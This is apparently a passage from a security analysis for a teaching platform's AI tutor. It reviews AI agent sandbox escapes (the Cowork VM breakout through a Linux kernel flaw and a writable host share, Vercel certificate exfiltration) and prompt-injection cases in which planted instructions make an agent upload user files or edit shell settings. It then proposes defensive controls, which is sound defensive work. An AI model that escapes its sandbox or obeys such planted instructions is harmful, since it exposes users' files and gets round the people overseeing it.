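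The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* explains that Cowork shared the Mac's file system with the virtual machine, with write access. Only root in the virtual machine was supposed to be able to use the share, but CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the Linux kernel, let the agent become root there. The agent could then reach every file the Mac's user could.

In the Cowork escape, the kernel inside the virtual machine failed, and the agent then got out through a share that Cowork had set up. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* accurately describes the result as breaking out of a virtual machine, but the boundary between the virtual machine and the Mac did not fail. The researchers attacked neither Apple's virtualization software nor macOS, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Claude Cowork Sandbox Escape Lets AI Agent Break Out of Linux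 VM*. In PwnEscape, the flaw was in the host's kernel instead of the virtual machine's.

Linux developers fixed CVE-2026-46331 in mid-June, about six weeks before the news reports. Updating the kernel in the virtual machine would have stopped this attack, but another flaw of the same kind would have exposed the Mac's files again. Cowork should have shared only the folders that the user had connected, with the Mac enforcing the limit. Root access in the virtual machine would then have opened only those folders.

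Anthropic closed the report as informative, and Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. People who still run it on their own computers remain exposed, and Accomplish AI advises them to limit which folders it can access. Techzine cites the company's estimate that about half a million Mac users were potentially vulnerable before the change.

DOJO's practice machines also share files, but only with the learner's own container, so a learner who becomes root on a practice machine gains much less than Cowork's agent did.

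### When does a flaw count as a vulnerability?

Anthropic also disagreed with the security company Armadin about Cowork for Windows. Armadin found that a program already running on the PC could have Cowork run commands as root inside the virtual machine, and could override the list of internet domains those commands were allowed to contact. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must first be able to run code on the PC.

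This is a fair argument if the attacker's program already has the user's rights, since it could steal the user's files without Cowork's help. The attacker might still be able to hide in the virtual machine. SC Media notes concerns that security software may not monitor activity inside such machines well.

A flaw can be serious even if the attacker needs to be on the computer already. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026) describes an error in the same Windows service, which ran with the highest rights on the PC. The service did not check whether a folder was a link to another location before creating files in it. An ordinary user could therefore make it create a file in a protected place, and might gain higher rights on the PC. Armadin's attack, by contrast, gave its user root rights only inside the virtual machine. Anthropic fixed this flaw in the Windows service.

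Another case is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's reply to Armadin. On Macs, Cowork started its virtual machine without checking whether somebody had altered the disk image, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-7574*. The attacker again already had to be running code as the user, yet the flaw has a CVE number. The number doesn't prove that Anthropic agreed it was a vulnerability, because others besides the software maker can have one assigned.

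Anthropic's argument is less reassuring on a school computer, where students run unfamiliar code as part of their course.

### Data that leaves through an approved server

Network rules can also fail even when every connection goes to an approved server. In October 2026, researchers at the start-up AIR found such a flaw in Vercel's sandbox, separate from PwnEscape. It involved certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity to each other, according to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026).

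AIR created a certificate that a program in the sandbox could send to an approved server. When that server processed the certificate, it sent the stolen information to a server the attacker controlled. This presumably worked because certificates can contain addresses for the recipient to consult. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server itself, so its network filter did not block the transfer.

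Vercel told AIR it needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. The company had not commented publicly when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out.

Other leaks were much simpler. Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a list of domains that included Anthropic's service for developers. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the company Prompt Armor in which planted instructions had the agent upload the user's files to that service with the attacker's account key, so the attacker could collect them from that account. Antigravity's browser tool had a similar weakness, because its default list of allowed domains included a site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests (Willison, 2025).

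Filtering by domain cannot distinguish the user's account on a service from the attacker's. A program outside the sandbox could do so by adding the user's key to each request and rejecting any that already contain a different key. That would have stopped the Cowork upload. It would probably not fix Vercel's certificate problem, so operators should also keep secrets out of a sandbox unless the work requires them.

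In 2026, misconfigured or poorly isolated test environments also let AI models reach real systems. *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (Borah, 2026) covers one such incident.

### What changes if the tutor can write?

SENSAI can't directly use any of these routes out of the sandbox, because it only answers in text. Suppose pwn.college let the tutor edit files in a learner's home directory to correct code.

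A learner downloads a project and asks the tutor to look through it before running anything. An attacker has left a comment in the code instructing AI readers to add a line to the shell's settings file. A tutor that can only read might repeat this as advice, which the learner could ignore, but one that can also write might add the line itself. The attacker's command would then run when the learner next opened a terminal, even though the learner never ran the project.

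The change would also persist with the home directory, so the command could run again weeks later, after the chat had disappeared. The `nosuid` option would not stop it, because the command would need only the learner's ordinary rights. With those, it could damage the learner's work or, if the container had network access, send old solutions to the attacker. In practice mode, it might also be able to use root's rights.

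A planted Git setting or editor task could also take effect on a laptop if the learner or an instructor copied the project there.

### Controls for a tutor that writes

A tutor needs much less write access than its learner has. The platform could have the tutor save its proposed changes in a separate folder, rather than protect a list of dangerous files, which would repeat the mistake in Cursor and Antigravity. This folder should be outside any project, because editors search projects for things to run. The learner could then compare the old and new versions and choose whether to apply the change. Beginners might still accept harmful code they didn't understand, but they could notice a change to a file they hadn't asked about.

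The platform should also record whether each file came from the user, the downloaded project or the agent, as Cohen and colleagues recommend. Other programs could then avoid automatically running files the agent wrote. The macOS label for files from sandboxed programs works similarly, but the Antigravity case shows that an attacker may be able to avoid a label attached to the file itself, so it would be better for DOJO to keep its record outside the learner's container.

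DOJO would also have to run the tutor under a separate account, because everything a learner runs belongs to the "hacker" account. The record would still be imperfect, because a learner who pasted the tutor's code into a new file would appear as its author. But it could help instructors judge how much of an assignment the tutor had written. For security, a record alone mainly helps people investigate after an incident.

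Running helper programs under the same limits as the agent does more to prevent harm, because it works even if nobody knew that a file could start a command. On DOJO, a learner's shell and Git already run inside the container, so staff should check which programs outside it open learners' files. For example, if a grading script on the host ran Git in a learner's folder, a planted setting could take effect on the host, much as one did through Cursor's Git extension. Staff could run the script in a disposable container with no passwords or network access, and instructors could inspect learners' projects in the same kind of container.

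The tutor should have no access to Docker's socket, which controls every learner's container. If the tutor needs to test code, the platform can give it one function that runs the current exercise's tests and accepts no options. The platform then wouldn't have to decide which commands are safe.

Schools that install coding agents on their own computers depend more on the makers' fixes. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, recommends Cursor 3.1.2 or later and notes that Codex's fix arrived in 0.95.0. Schools should use at least Codex 0.128.0, which also has the later Git fix. Miner also advises them to review editor settings, Git hooks and Python environments before anyone opens a project. A teacher can do this for a starter project for the whole class, but not for everything that students download.
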